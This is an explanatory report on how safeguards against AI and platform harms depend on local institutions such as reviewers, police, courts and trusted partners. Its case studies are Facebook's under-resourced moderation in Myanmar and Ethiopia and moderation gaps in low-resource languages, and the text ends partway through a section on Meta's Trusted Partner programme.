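# AI safeguards that depend on local institutions, and what happens where those institutions are weak

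## How can an AI safeguard depend on a local institution?

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to prevent, detect, stop or repair harm from the use of an AI system. Some safeguards work entirely inside the provider's software. A chatbot's refusal to give bomb-making instructions, for example, is a model-level safeguard and requires no action by an outside body. Other safeguards depend on people or institutions outside the company. A referral passes a person or a case to one of them, such as a helpline, a relative or the police. A downstream defence acts after the AI has produced something, as when a bank's fraud check stops a payment or a court orders a website to take down an image.

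Referrals and downstream defences depend on institutional capacity, meaning the ability of a country's public bodies, courts, support services and civil society to receive a problem and act on it competently. AI companies offer their products in many countries where they have no employees, and institutional capacity varies widely across these countries. Social media companies had the same problem earlier, when their platforms spread to countries for which they had hired few moderators. When a safeguard fails in such a country, the reason may be that the country lacks the institution, or that the company chose not to build something it could have built.

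### A threat written in Amharic

Suppose a man in Ethiopia posts a message in Amharic, one of the country's main languages. The message names a woman in his town and hints that someone will hurt her. The platform's automatic classifier flags it. This step, called detection, has not yet changed anything for the woman.

Next, somebody has to understand the message in context. Amharic is a low-resource language, meaning it has little digital text or labelled data for training AI, however many people speak it, so the classifier is less reliable than it would be in English. For *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) collected tweets in 15 African languages and asked trained native speakers to label them as hateful, abusive or neutral. Although the team searched for hostile posts, partly with lists of hateful and abusive keywords, 27% of the Amharic posts in the final collection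 were neutral. Keywords mislead in other languages too. The Hausa word *aboki*, for example, means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. Native speakers did not always agree either. Their agreement score for Amharic was 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With three labels, that means two annotators picked the same one about three times in four. Hate speech differs from threats, but a veiled threat is hardly easier to interpret.

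If a reviewer decides that the threat is real, the platform has to report it to someone who can help. It needs a working address, a legal basis for handing over the man's details, and a recipient who reads the report. The police must then find the man or warn the woman, and a court may have to issue an order against him. The last step is a penalty that deters him and others from trying again or, if the attack has already happened, medical care, shelter and counselling for the woman.

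The five steps depend on reviewers who know the language, reporting channels, police and courts, and support services. A company can supply only some of these. It can hire reviewers anywhere that people speak the language. Muhammad and colleagues found no annotators for African languages on the usual crowdwork platforms, so they recruited and trained their own, including 11 for Amharic. Sorting about 5,000 old tweets is a much smaller job than watching a live feed, but if a university project could find and train people to do it, a shortage of Amharic reviewers at a large company looks more like a decision than a result of conditions in Ethiopia. A reporting channel needs a willing party at both ends, and a company can build only its own half. It can pay for some support services, but it cannot quickly create a shelter network where none exists. It cannot supply police or courts, and in some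 places it is unsafe to report threats to them, because the officer who receives the report may sympathise with the man who wrote the threat.

### The arithmetic of a chain

If every step must succeed before anyone is protected, the chance of protection is a product. Write D for detecting the threat, U for understanding it, R for a report reaching a competent body and A for that body acting in time. Then:

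P(protection) = P(D) × P(U given D) × P(R given D and U) × P(A given D, U and R)

Each factor is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones did, so the formula does not assume the steps are independent. Deterrence and repair come after action, and including them would add a fifth factor.

The following numbers are invented. In a country with strong institutions, the four chances are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. Their product is 0.583, so someone acts in time on about 583 of every 1,000 real threats. In a country with weak institutions, the chances are 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. None of these looks hopeless on its own, but their product is 0.018, so someone acts in time on only 18 of every 1,000.

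Now suppose the company improves its classifier, so that detection in the weak country rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and matches the strong one. The product rises from 0.018 to 0.027, so nine more people in 1,000 get help. Even a perfect classifier would raise it only to 0.03. Raising action alone from 0.2 to 0.8 gives 0.072, and raising both reporting and action to the strong country's level gives 0.216. The product can never exceed its smallest factor. An equal proportional improvement at any step raises the product by the same amount, but a step at 0.2 has much more room to improve than one already at 0.6.

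This matters because detection is the easiest step for an AI company to work on. Improving detection can also backfire, because a more sensitive classifier sends more posts to the same few reviewers, who then have less time for each. If detection rises to 0.9 while understanding falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the product is 0.016, slightly worse than before the change.

The model is crude, and some of what it leaves out makes weak countries look worse than they are:

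- **Deterrence.** The product covers only threats that people have already posted. A police force that acts on one report in five may still put some people off, and those threats never enter the count.
- **Backup routes.** The woman's brother may see the post, or a neighbour may warn her. If an independent route of this kind works one time in ten, her chance of protection in the weak country is 1 − (0.982 × 0.9), or about 0.12, more than six times what the official chain offers.
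- **Shorter chains.** The platform can delete the post itself, which takes only detection and understanding. In the weak country that succeeds with a chance of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Deletion does nothing about a man who knows where she lives, but it does stop the post from recruiting others.

The formula also omits the harm that a response can do. It counts any action as a success, even when an officer uses the report to harass the woman or her family. Where the police are dangerous, making a report more likely may do more harm than good.

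### Do most markets lack this capacity?

People who write about AI in poorer countries often treat weak institutions as the norm there. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, count more than 130 countries in the Global South, excluding China and Singapore, and list weak state institutions among the problems those countries share. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, expect the risks of AI to fall disproportionately on states with fewer resources to absorb shocks. Whether institutions in most deployment markets lack the capacity to carry out their part of a safeguard depends on where people use AI, how one measures capacity, and how much capacity is enough.

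The widest measure of use, Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), estimates from the company's own usage data that 17.8% of the world's working-age people used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026, with rates of 27.5% in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South. These figures imply that about 80% of working-age people, and about 69% of users, live in the South. The estimate is weakest for many countries in sub-Saharan Africa, where this question most needs good data. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that Microsoft has too little data for these countries and assigns them their region's average.

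The World Justice Project's Rule of Law Index is the closest thing to a general measure of capacity. It uses surveys of households and experts in 143 countries, which hold 95% of the world's population, and scores each country from 0 to 1 on matters such as corruption, order and security, and civil and criminal justice. It is therefore a fair proxy for the capacity of police and courts, but a poor one for that of language reviewers or shelters. In the 2025 edition, the global average was 0.55 and Malta ranked 31st with 0.67, according to MaltaToday's *Malta slips one place in global rule of law rankings*. In the 2026 edition, published in October, New Zealand ranked seventh with 0.83, according to LawFuel's *New Zealand Slips in Global Rule of Law Rankings* (2026).

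Laws and public bodies provide another measure. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) examined what 135 governments had done about AI up to September 2025. A narrower survey, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), looked at 24 countries. Comparing their counts shows how much the result depends on the test used.

| Test of capacity | Countries that pass | Share | Source |
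|---|---|---|---|
| Some government commitment to responsible AI | 128 of 135 | 95% | Adams and colleagues |
| A national AI policy or equivalent | 73 of 135 | 54% | Adams and colleagues |
| A framework that addresses AI-facilitated misinformation and violence | 49 of 135 | 36% | Adams and colleagues |
| Arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses | 6 of 24 | 25% | *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* |
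| A rule-of-law score at least equal to Malta's (2025) | about 31 of 143 | 22% | MaltaToday |
| An independent body that oversees AI | 28 of 135 | 21% | Adams and colleagues |

Most countries pass the lenient tests, but roughly four in five fail the strict ones. The strict tests are closer to what the woman in the example needs, because she needs someone to respond to a report, not just a policy document. Adams and colleagues found evidence in only 55% of cases that governments were carrying out their AI frameworks, and in 45% of cases in the Global South. The most common activity was training courses and workshops, which 70 countries had run. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* likewise complains that governance debates in general tend to focus on whether a country has adopted a strategy, and much less often on whether it can carry one out.

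None of these AI-specific counts fits the Amharic case exactly, because threatening to hurt someone is a matter for ordinary criminal law, and a country with no AI policy may still prosecute it well. A country can also have an AI institution that doesn't handle threats. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) points out that only Kenya and Singapore represent the Global South among the eleven members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and that the institutes exist to study the most advanced models. Kenya's membership does not give it an office that takes reports of threats.

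The Global South's share is similar whether one counts countries or users. It contains 98 of the 135 countries that Adams and colleagues assessed, or 73%, and Microsoft's figures imply that it has 69% of users. But the Global South is only a rough proxy for weak institutions. Adams and colleagues include Singapore and Saudi Arabia in it, and Microsoft's version must include both China and India, because it holds 80% of working-age people.

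For a single product, the difference between counting countries and counting users can be large, because a few countries hold so many of the users. India had 100 million of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users in February 2026, according to TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market*. Reclassifying India as having or lacking capacity therefore changes the count of countries by one in 143 and the count of ChatGPT users by one in eight. The United States is the largest market for ChatGPT and accounts for 21.6% of Claude use, by Anthropic's figures. It ranked 27th in the 2025 Rule of Law Index, according to Business Law Today's *Rule of Law Recession Accelerates as Authoritarian Trend Deepens, WJP Index Finds*. It would therefore count as having capacity if the threshold were Malta's score, but not if the threshold were the top 25. A threshold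 that places the largest market for both chatbots among the countries that lack capacity is probably in the wrong place for this purpose.

The balance of AI use between countries is also shifting. Income per person still explains much of the unevenness in who uses Claude (Anthropic, 2026). India, though second in total use, ranked only 98th of 116 countries per person in March 2026, according to Business Today's *India ranks low on Claude usage* (2026). But OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that countries low on the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy, have had the fastest relative growth in weekly users since July 2023. In absolute terms, Microsoft's figures show a larger gain in the North, at 2.8 percentage points in the latest quarter, than in the South, at 1.3. Meanwhile, Atlantic Council's *2026 Freedom and Prosperity Indexes*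 (2026) records a significant worldwide decline in the rule of law since 2020, although the 2026 Rule of Law Index suggests that the decline has slowed, according to Säfvelin's *Auktoritarism är inte längre en trend* (2026).

So the claim holds only in a restricted form. Most countries fall short of a demanding standard for courts or oversight, and most users probably live in such countries. That does not mean most countries can do nothing with a report, and the indices do little to explain why a country falls short. In forewords to the *Global Index on Responsible AI*, Robert Opp of the United Nations Development Programme and Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, disagree about the reason. Opp attributes weak implementation to structural conditions such as financing, technical skill and bargaining power. Dhar rejects the idea of a capacity deficit and attributes the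 problem almost entirely to bargaining power, because governments struggle to bind companies whose technology they depend on. As evidence that countries do not lack legal skill, he cites Peru, which has written one of the most comprehensive binding AI laws in the Global South. If Dhar is right, some of what looks like a country's weakness is a company's choice that no government was in a position to forbid. One finding in the index fits this reading: 47 countries have frameworks on cultural and linguistic diversity in AI, but few require developers to adapt their systems to local contexts.

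A single national score also leaves out differences within a country. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (2026) reviews work that divides the capacity gap into several gaps, including a shortage of technical staff and an inability to turn international norms into domestic enforcement. A country can have one of these without the other. Capacity also varies by type of harm. A country may have a competent bank regulator but no shelter for women who receive threats. Even New Zealand was uneven in 2026, ranking fourth in the world for constraints on government power and 19th for order and security.

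Within Ethiopia, the differences start at the second step of the chain. Ethiopians speak Oromo, Tigrinya and Somali as well as Amharic. When Muhammad and colleagues gathered their tweets, Twitter's data tools supported Amharic and Tigrinya but not Oromo or Somali. Annotators agreed on about three in four Amharic and Oromo posts, but on fewer than two in three Tigrinya and Somali posts. If the same threat were sent to a woman in the Somali-speaking east, the reviewer would have worse tools and be less certain what it meant, even before it mattered whether the local police would come.

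## What happened where platforms had few local moderators?

Facebook faced a problem like the Amharic threat on a national scale, first in Myanmar and then in Ethiopia. In Myanmar, users posted attacks on the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, for years before some 700,000 Rohingya fled an army crackdown that began in August 2017. In Ethiopia, incitement against Tigrayans spread on the platform during a civil war that began in November 2020. In both countries the company, which renamed itself Meta in late 2021, had few reviewers who could read the posts.

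### Myanmar before 2018

In 2012, 1.1% of people in Myanmar used the internet. By 2018, Facebook had 18 million users there, about a third of the population, and many of them used no other site. *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (Stecklow, 2018), a Reuters investigation, drew on former reviewers and on employees' messages in a private chat group. In 2014, Facebook had one Burmese-speaking reviewer, a contractor in Dublin. A second started in early 2015, and that year there were about four in total, split between Dublin and Manila, for 7.3 million active users in Myanmar.

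The consultancy Accenture ran the outsourced operation, which began in Manila without any Burmese speakers. When reviewers could not read a post, they told Facebook and left the company to deal with it. Former reviewers told Stecklow that they often judged 1,000 or more items a day, sometimes in only a few seconds each, and that they were trained to lean towards leaving posts up. Facebook replied that it set no quota. Reviewers worked through a queue of mostly user-reported posts and did not search for hate speech themselves. The reporting system was at first in English, which most people in Myanmar do not speak.

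In July 2014 a false rumour that a Muslim man had raped a Buddhist woman spread on Facebook and elsewhere. Riots followed in the city of Mandalay, and two men died. The government briefly blocked Facebook, and the company then agreed to take reports of false stories by email. A consultant who helped arrange this told Stecklow that officials had to translate the posts into English before the company could deal with them. The officials did their part of the reporting, but Facebook lacked the capacity to handle the posts untranslated.

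The company's software also handled Burmese text poorly. Most of the world stores text in Unicode, a standard that gives each character a code. More than 90% of phones in Myanmar used a rival system called Zawgyi, according to *Update on Myanmar* (Su, 2018), a post by a Facebook product manager. Text from one system looks garbled in the other, as Facebook engineers explained in *Integrating autoconversion*. The incompatibility made automatic detection harder and prevented people with Zawgyi phones from properly reading Facebook's help pages. Facebook's translation tool also turned a Burmese post that called for killing every Muslim in the country into "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." Facebook told Stecklow that it used a different system to detect hate speech, so the mistranslation is not direct evidence about detection. The company withdrew the translation feature a few weeks later,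 according to The Star's *Facebook removes Burmese translation feature after Reuters report* (2018).

Researchers and activists had been warning the company about this since 2013. In 2015 the technology entrepreneur David Madden told about a dozen employees at its headquarters that people were using the platform to stir up hatred of Muslims. In August 2018 Reuters and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, still found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking the Rohingya or other Muslims, some of which had been up for six years.

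In the same year, the United Nations fact-finding mission on Myanmar called Facebook's response "slow and ineffective", though improved in recent months. It criticised the state much more harshly. It found that the army was the main perpetrator of the violence and that there was enough evidence to justify investigating and prosecuting senior officers for genocide. It also found that civilian authorities had condoned the hate campaigns, while officials used the law to arrest journalists and other critics. Better reviewers could have removed more posts, but further action would have depended on police and courts tied to the people behind the attacks. The mission did not estimate how much of the violence Facebook had caused. It called for an independent inquiry into that question and regretted that the company could not supply figures for Myanmar.

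Meanwhile, Facebook commissioned its own assessment from the non-profit BSR, whose staff consulted about 60 people on two visits to Myanmar. Facebook paid for the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), but BSR kept editorial control. BSR did not audit Facebook or test how well it carried out its policies. It found that Facebook had no staff or offices in Myanmar, and recommended a team that understood the country, a stricter reading of the rule on misinformation that could lead to violence, and a way to preserve deleted posts as evidence. It also warned that Facebook could not solve the problem alone, because the rule of law was weak and vague statutes allowed the authorities to prosecute people for what they posted. In *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) accepted on the company's behalf that it had not done enough before 2018.

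### Myanmar since 2018

Facebook expanded its Burmese team quickly once it decided to. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, told US senators in April 2018 that the company was hiring dozens more Burmese speakers, and by November it had 99.

| Date | Facebook users in Myanmar | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Users per reviewer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 7.3 million | about 4 | about 1.8 million | Stecklow |
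| June 2018 | about 20 million | just over 60 | about 330,000 | BSR, Su |
| November 2018 | about 20 million | 99 | about 200,000 | BSR, Warofka |

Facebook's own systems and staff also found a growing share of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar before any user reported it. The share rose from 13% in the last quarter of 2017 to 52% in the second quarter of 2018 and 63% in the third, when the company acted on about 64,000 items. These percentages don't measure how much hate speech Facebook missed, and they can rise simply because users report less.

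The company also acted directly against the army, removing senior officers from the platform in August 2018. Facebook (2018) later described taking down pages with names such as Beauty and Classic that had spread military propaganda disguised as entertainment. The company preserved the deleted material and by August 2020 had begun passing it to a UN body that collects evidence of international crimes. It did not need help from Myanmar's police or courts to delete posts or keep evidence.

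Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026), the most recent test, found 232 Facebook posts between August 2025 and July 2026 that international law would allow or require a state to restrict. More than half of them attacked the Rohingya. The group watched each post for a month, reported those that remained, and appealed where Facebook rejected the report. More than half of the posts disappeared before the group reported them and more than a third were still up at the end, so reports and appeals accounted for the removal of less than a sixth.

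The sample probably missed posts that Facebook deleted within minutes, which makes the company look worse. But users may have deleted some of the vanished posts themselves, which would make it look better. Human Rights Myanmar also reported the most dangerous posts at once and left them out of the data, so the results do not show how Facebook handles the worst cases. Still, a removal rate of about half is a clear improvement on 2018, when Reuters could find posts that had been up for six years. Some of that improvement may already be fading. Human Rights Myanmar cites Facebook's global transparency data, which show a sharp fall in proactive moderation after Zuckerberg announced an approach he called "more speech, fewer mistakes" in early 2025.

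### Ethiopia

Facebook already considered Ethiopia high-risk when war broke out in the northern region of Tigray. In *An Update on Our Longstanding Work to Protect People in Ethiopia*, a company post from late 2021, Ndegwa and Smith wrote that the country had been moved into the highest risk category two years earlier. Yet the company did not translate its rules into Amharic until 2020, after the murder of the Oromo singer Hachalu Hundesa that June set off mob violence. Digital rights groups wrote to the company that month to warn that posts on the platform could lead to attacks on minorities.

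Language coverage also came late. Crisis Group's *What Facebook Does (and Doesn’t) Have to Do with Ethiopia’s Ethnic Violence* (2023) dates the first work on detecting harmful posts in Amharic and Oromo to the end of 2020, when the war had already begun. A year later, according to Ndegwa and Smith, reviewers could handle Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya, but automatic detection of hate speech still did not cover Tigrinya, the main language of Tigray, or any other Ethiopian language besides Amharic and Oromo. Sources close to Meta, however, told Crisis Group that the company did not hire moderators familiar with at least two Ethiopian languages until 2022. The two accounts could both be true if the earlier reviewers each knew only one of the languages, but Meta has not published the staffing figures needed to check this.

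Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023) takes its title from the words of Abrham Meareg, whose father, Meareg Amare, was a Tigrayan professor. Abrham had seen Facebook posts that gave his father's name, photograph and workplace and linked him to the party that governed Tigray. He reported the posts repeatedly. On 3 November 2021, a few weeks after the posts appeared, attackers killed the professor outside his home. Abrham believes the posts led to the killing and has taken that claim to a Kenyan court. The timing is consistent with his claim but does not prove it. During the war, Meta temporarily banned claims that a named person was a spy, traitor or informant. That rule seems to cover these posts, but it is unclear whether it was in force when Abrham reported them.

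Amnesty concluded that Meta had contributed to serious abuses against Tigrayans by investing too little in moderation, which covered four of Ethiopia's 85 languages, and by using ranking algorithms that promoted inflammatory posts because they attracted comments and shares. The four languages include the most widely spoken, so the gap in moderation was smaller than the count makes it look. Ranking matters more as a cause, because an algorithm that spreads hateful posts faster than reviewers can read them would do so even with a larger team. Some of the posts came from the country's leadership. In July 2021 the prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, called Tigrayan forces "weeds" and a "cancer" on Facebook. Users shared the post more than 8,000 times, and it was still up in October 2023.

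Meta told Amnesty it disagreed with the findings but could not comment further because of the litigation. In their earlier post, Ndegwa and Smith called the company's work in Ethiopia "industry-leading". They reported that it had acted on more than 92,000 items of hate speech there between May and October 2021, and had found 98% of them before any user reported them. User reports therefore accounted for only about 1,800 items in six months of civil war. Either the classifiers were very good, or few reports were getting through. Abrham Meareg's experience suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right.

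Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation and former Meta partner, agrees that the company underinvested. But it attributes most of the killing to the war itself, which grew out of a constitutional dispute and a power struggle between Tigray's leaders and the federal government. It argues that social media amplified and accelerated existing tensions. Less than 10% of Ethiopians used Facebook, which supports this argument, though rumours can reach people who don't use the site, and one attacker who knows a person's name and workplace is enough to kill them. Crisis Group also identifies a problem that more reviewers could not have solved. Decades of repression had left Ethiopia without a strong independent press, so even a reviewer who fully understood a claim about a massacre might have had no reliable way to check it.

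### How Facebook distributed its safety work

Much of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released in 2021. In one, staff put Ethiopia at "dire" risk of violence and rated the company's capacity to respond to violent and inciting posts there at zero out of three. In another, an employee acknowledged that Facebook lacked people to review Ethiopian content before the 2021 election. Amnesty International quotes a document about "soft actions", such as slowing the spread of a post without deleting it. According to the document, Zuckerberg did not want to apply them widely, and the company would not launch them if they materially reduced its main measure of user interaction. The company planned to use them in Ethiopia only as a temporary experiment.

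The documents also show that Facebook sorted countries into tiers by their risk of violence and sent in a temporary response team when a country crossed a threshold. These teams lasted a few months at most, and a source familiar with the approach told Crisis Group that help might arrive too late. Facebook credited automatic detection with finding 97% of the hate speech it removed, but the same leak showed that its classifiers could not adequately recognise hate speech in Amharic or Oromo. In 2023 the company still moderated content in only 70 of the more than 110 languages it operated in.

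*Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) cites a 2021 news report that 87% of Meta's global budget for misinformation went to the United States, which had 10% of its users. That is about 60 times as much per American user as per user elsewhere. The figure covers only misinformation, so the gap may have been smaller for other safety work, such as reviewing hate speech.

The South African publication *The Continent* used Haugen's documents to calculate that Facebook had one moderator for roughly every 64,000 Ethiopians, but the calculation probably counted only Facebook users. Fewer than one Ethiopian in ten was on the platform, so that would imply fewer than 200 moderators. Counting the whole population of well over 100 million would imply more than 1,500, which is hard to reconcile with a capacity score of zero.

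More recent numbers are scarce. The contractor that ran Meta's moderation hub in Nairobi closed it in January 2023, while Meta was cutting jobs worldwide. Meta said it would maintain its moderation, and by then its detection software covered Somali and Tigrinya as well as Amharic and Oromo. But Meta has published no count of reviewers by country that would show whether the Burmese team still has close to 99 people, or how many reviewers now read Tigrinya.

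### Four languages without a war

Myanmar and Ethiopia are extreme cases. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, covers more ordinary conditions. It compares moderation in four low-resource languages: Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. Between 2024 and 2025, the researchers surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries and interviewed 69 people, including moderators, company staff and content creators. They also held focus groups with 25 users in North Africa and roundtables with 39 language technology experts.

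| Language | Countries surveyed | Had content removed or restricted | Worried about removals | Worried about hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | India, Sri Lanka | 58% | 78% | 82% |
| Quechua | Peru, Ecuador, Bolivia | 42% | 69% | 77% |
| Maghrebi Arabic | Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia | 41% | 62% | 77% |
| Kiswahili | Kenya, Tanzania | 22% | 50% | 76% |

Local partner organisations distributed the survey, so the respondents were probably more engaged with these issues than the average user. The answers are also self-reported, and nobody checked whether the removed posts had broken a rule. The differences between languages may therefore reflect who answered as much as how platforms behaved. But in every group at least three-quarters of respondents worried about hate speech, and in three of the four groups a clear majority also worried that platforms would remove too much.

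These complaints can both be true, because a system that understands a language badly misses abuse and also removes harmless posts. If 1,000 of 100,000 posts are abusive, a system that judges 95% of each kind correctly misses 50 abusive posts and removes 4,950 harmless ones. At 80% accuracy, it misses 200 and removes 19,800. Making it stricter would catch more abuse but also remove more harmless posts. One user told the researchers that a platform had left up harassing messages despite repeated reports, then deleted the screenshots the user posted to expose them.

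The interviews help explain where the errors come from. Platforms hire many of their moderators through outsourcing firms, and Elswah and colleagues identified four that dominate in these languages: Teleperformance, Majorel, Sama and Concentrix. Nobody they consulted would name a vendor for Tamil, so the finding covers only three languages. The firms run sites in Kenya, Morocco, Tunisia and Peru for clients that include Meta and TikTok. Teleperformance has since bought Majorel.

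Moderators in these firms often review dialects they do not speak. A Tunisian might receive posts from the Gulf. Vendors in Kenya recruit mostly Kenyans, partly to avoid visa paperwork, and those recruits also judge Tanzanian Kiswahili. Some Quechua varieties differ greatly from each other, yet some major companies expect a few speakers to cover them all and to review Spanish posts from across South America. Some companies machine-translated Tamil posts into English, and "reviewers are not told what the original language was", according to the Tamil part of the study, quoted in Iyer's *Lost in Translation* (2025).

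Working conditions make careful reading even harder. Some moderators had answered advertisements for "customer service" and learned what the job was only in training, which usually lasted two weeks and relied on Western examples. They had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day or lose income. An eight-hour shift with an hour's break allows 25 to 36 seconds for each item. Some firms deducted any pause after a disturbing video from that break. Elswah and colleagues describe moderators across the four cases as overworked and underpaid, with little psychological support.

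Even careful moderators who are native speakers have to apply rules that other people wrote. Former Quechua moderators worked with policies translated from English into Spanish, and abusive terms with no Spanish equivalent stayed up because they matched no rule. Tamil users said that platforms ignored caste-based harassment because the American policies did not mention it. Meta, X and YouTube apply largely the same rules everywhere, which makes it easier for them to resist governments that want special treatment. TikTok adapts some of its rules by region. Its moderators would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from the Gulf but allow it if it came from Tunisia. This respects local custom at the expense of people who want to challenge it. Several moderators also admitted that they forgot which version applied where.

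Several Quechua speakers said they posted in Quechua when they expected the platform to remove the same words in Spanish, because Quechua often went unmoderated. The lack of moderation can give political activists useful freedom, but it also leaves room for abuse. Quechua users reported more harassment when they wrote in Quechua than in Spanish.

### Why automated moderation fails in these languages

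A company with too few reviewers can rely more on software. Shahid and colleagues interviewed 22 AI experts about why that works badly in the same four languages. Fifteen spoke one of those languages natively, and four worked in safety teams at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok. The experts described problems at every stage of building a classifier.

Hateful language changes quickly. During the violence around Kenya's 2007 election, people used *madoadoa*, meaning "spots", to incite hatred, but by the 2022 election they were using phrases from a popular song. Researchers need recent posts to keep up, but Meta, X and Reddit have restricted access to theirs. Companies have plenty of posts but do not always label them well. One practitioner said their company had asked Kenyan moderators to label Swahili dialects they did not understand. Annotators can also miss context. A Tamil researcher explained that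 a casual annotator would rate "you are my sweetheart" as harmless, while women who had experienced online harassment recognised it as part of a pattern.

Before a model can process text, software has to cut it into pieces called tokens. The usual methods choose the cuts by how often letters appear together. This works well in English, which has short words and a huge amount of text, but Quechua builds long words out of meaningful parts. *Rimanqakuma*, "they will definitely speak", combines *rima* (speak), *nqa* (a marker of the future) and *kuma* (emphasis). A method that cuts in the wrong places produces meaningless fragments, and the model learns little from them. A Quechua linguist reported much better results from a tokeniser that followed the grammar. A related step, which reduces words to their roots, can turn a Tamil word for nipples, common in sexual harassment, into a harmless word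 for "sprout".

The models learn mostly from English text. Adding more languages to a model of fixed size can make it worse at all of them, which researchers call the curse of multilinguality. Users also mix languages within a sentence or write Tamil in Latin letters, and tools that expect one language at a time often misidentify the language.

These are experts' accounts rather than measured error rates, so they identify faults without showing how large each one is. They also suggest that data scarcity is not the only cause. Some obstacles come from local conditions. For example, Swahili researchers could not buy the processors they needed in Kenya or Tanzania. Other obstacles come from companies. Small local developers said that large firms wanted their tools and datasets only if they could get them for free. A former Meta employee said that the safety team put the United States first because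 most of the revenue came from Western markets.

### Weak country or company choice?

Most of the evidence suggests that Facebook, more than Myanmar's weak institutions, was responsible for failures to detect and understand posts. The company went from about four Burmese-speaking reviewers to 99 in roughly three years, even though Myanmar's institutions had not improved. It did not need to hire inside the country. Accenture had moved the work to Kuala Lumpur in 2016 because Burmese speakers were easier to recruit there, and it paid them about $850 to $1,000 a month. Facebook reported a net income of $15.9 billion for 2017. A former employee told Amnesty International that the company was reluctant to hire for every country and staffed only the "important" ones.

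The later steps depended on institutions that Facebook could not have provided, such as an army that protected the Rohingya in Myanmar or a press that could verify reports from the front in Ethiopia. The difficulties with Burmese text were only partly outside Facebook's control. Myanmar had adopted an unusual encoding, but Facebook was able to build converters once it tried.

It is much harder to say how many lives better moderation would have saved. Myanmar and Ethiopia drew attention because of mass violence, and there is no similar country with plenty of moderators to compare them with. Comparing Myanmar before and after it gained reviewers is also unreliable, because most of them arrived after the Rohingya had fled, and a military coup in 2021 changed the country again. Money alone is clearly not enough. The United States received most of Meta's misinformation budget, and critics still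 blamed the company over the riot at the Capitol in January 2021.

Better data would help narrow the range. In 2018 the UN mission considered country-level figures on hate speech essential for judging Facebook's response. Eight years later, Human Rights Myanmar had to collect posts by hand because the platforms still published no such figures.

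## Did reporting channels and courts fill the gap?

A platform with too few reviewers can ask outside organisations what a post means and how dangerous it is. If that fails, victims can try to sue. People in Ethiopia had both options on paper. Civil society groups there had a priority channel to Facebook, and Abrham Meareg's claim over his father's killing has been before a Kenyan court since December 2022.

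### How the Trusted Partner channel works

Meta lets selected non-profits, which it calls trusted partners, report dangerous content without joining the queue for ordinary users. In February 2023 the programme included 465 organisations in 122 countries, according to Internews' *Safety at Stake* (2023). They ranged from small groups in conflict zones to international human rights bodies. Internews, a non-profit that supports independent media, is itself a partner.

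Partners report death and rape threats, hacked accounts, the impersonation of journalists and other problems by email or through a tool in the app. Meta told Internews that a team working around the clock assesses each report without automation and prioritizes anything that might lead to imminent harm. The team brings in a native speaker if the post is not in English, and it may pass borderline cases to the staff who write the rules. Meta then removes the post, restores an account or does nothing, and informs the partner.

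Some of Meta's rules depend on escalation of this kind. The rule on misinformation and harm covers false claims and untraceable rumours that are likely to contribute directly to imminent violence. Applying it requires establishing that a claim is false or untraceable, and that it could get someone hurt in that place at that time. Meta's policy assigns both judgements to outsiders, with an authoritative third party determining whether the claim is false and expert partners assessing the danger. Classifiers can't make these judgements, nor can hurried reviewers who have never been to the town.

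Veiled threats also fall under the escalation-only rules, according to Meta's *Human Rights Report* for 2023. One partner told Internews about posts that identified a person and invited readers to "kiss him", which in that context meant "kill him". The partner explained the phrase to Meta, but the company showed no interest. In a country without a partner, Meta might not have heard the explanation at all. Internews counted 73 countries with no partner of their own, although regional organisations cover some of them.

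### What partners told Internews

In 2021, Internews proposed reviewing the programme with Meta, which agreed but withdrew the following year. Internews went ahead, drawing on its own experience and on interviews, surveys and informal discussions with 24 partners, about 5% of the total.

Almost all the partners Internews interviewed had waited more than a month for at least one reply, and more than a third had waited several months. Internews waited 232 days, from June 2022 to February 2023, for an answer to its own report about incitement against LGBT people. Meta decided that the posts broke no rule. Almost every partner had also sent reports that received only an automatic acknowledgement, and two had given up on the channel.

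One partner reported posts that falsely called a man a member of Islamic State, including one with a doctored photograph. Meta replied that the posts did not violate its standards. It took them down only after the man was killed and the partner sent it a news article about the murder. Outsiders cannot check this account because the partner is anonymous, and the account does not show that the posts led to the killing. But the misinformation and harm rule exists for cases like this, and partners in several countries described similar ones.

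Outside Ukraine, the partners with the best results often avoided the official channel and messaged a Meta employee on WhatsApp or Signal. One group's results improved dramatically when Meta appointed a new contact who understood the country. Such an arrangement ends when the employee leaves, and it does not help partners who have no personal contact. Some reports probably never arrived, because Meta accepted emails only from registered addresses and allowed Internews at most six. Anyone who wrote from another address received no error message.

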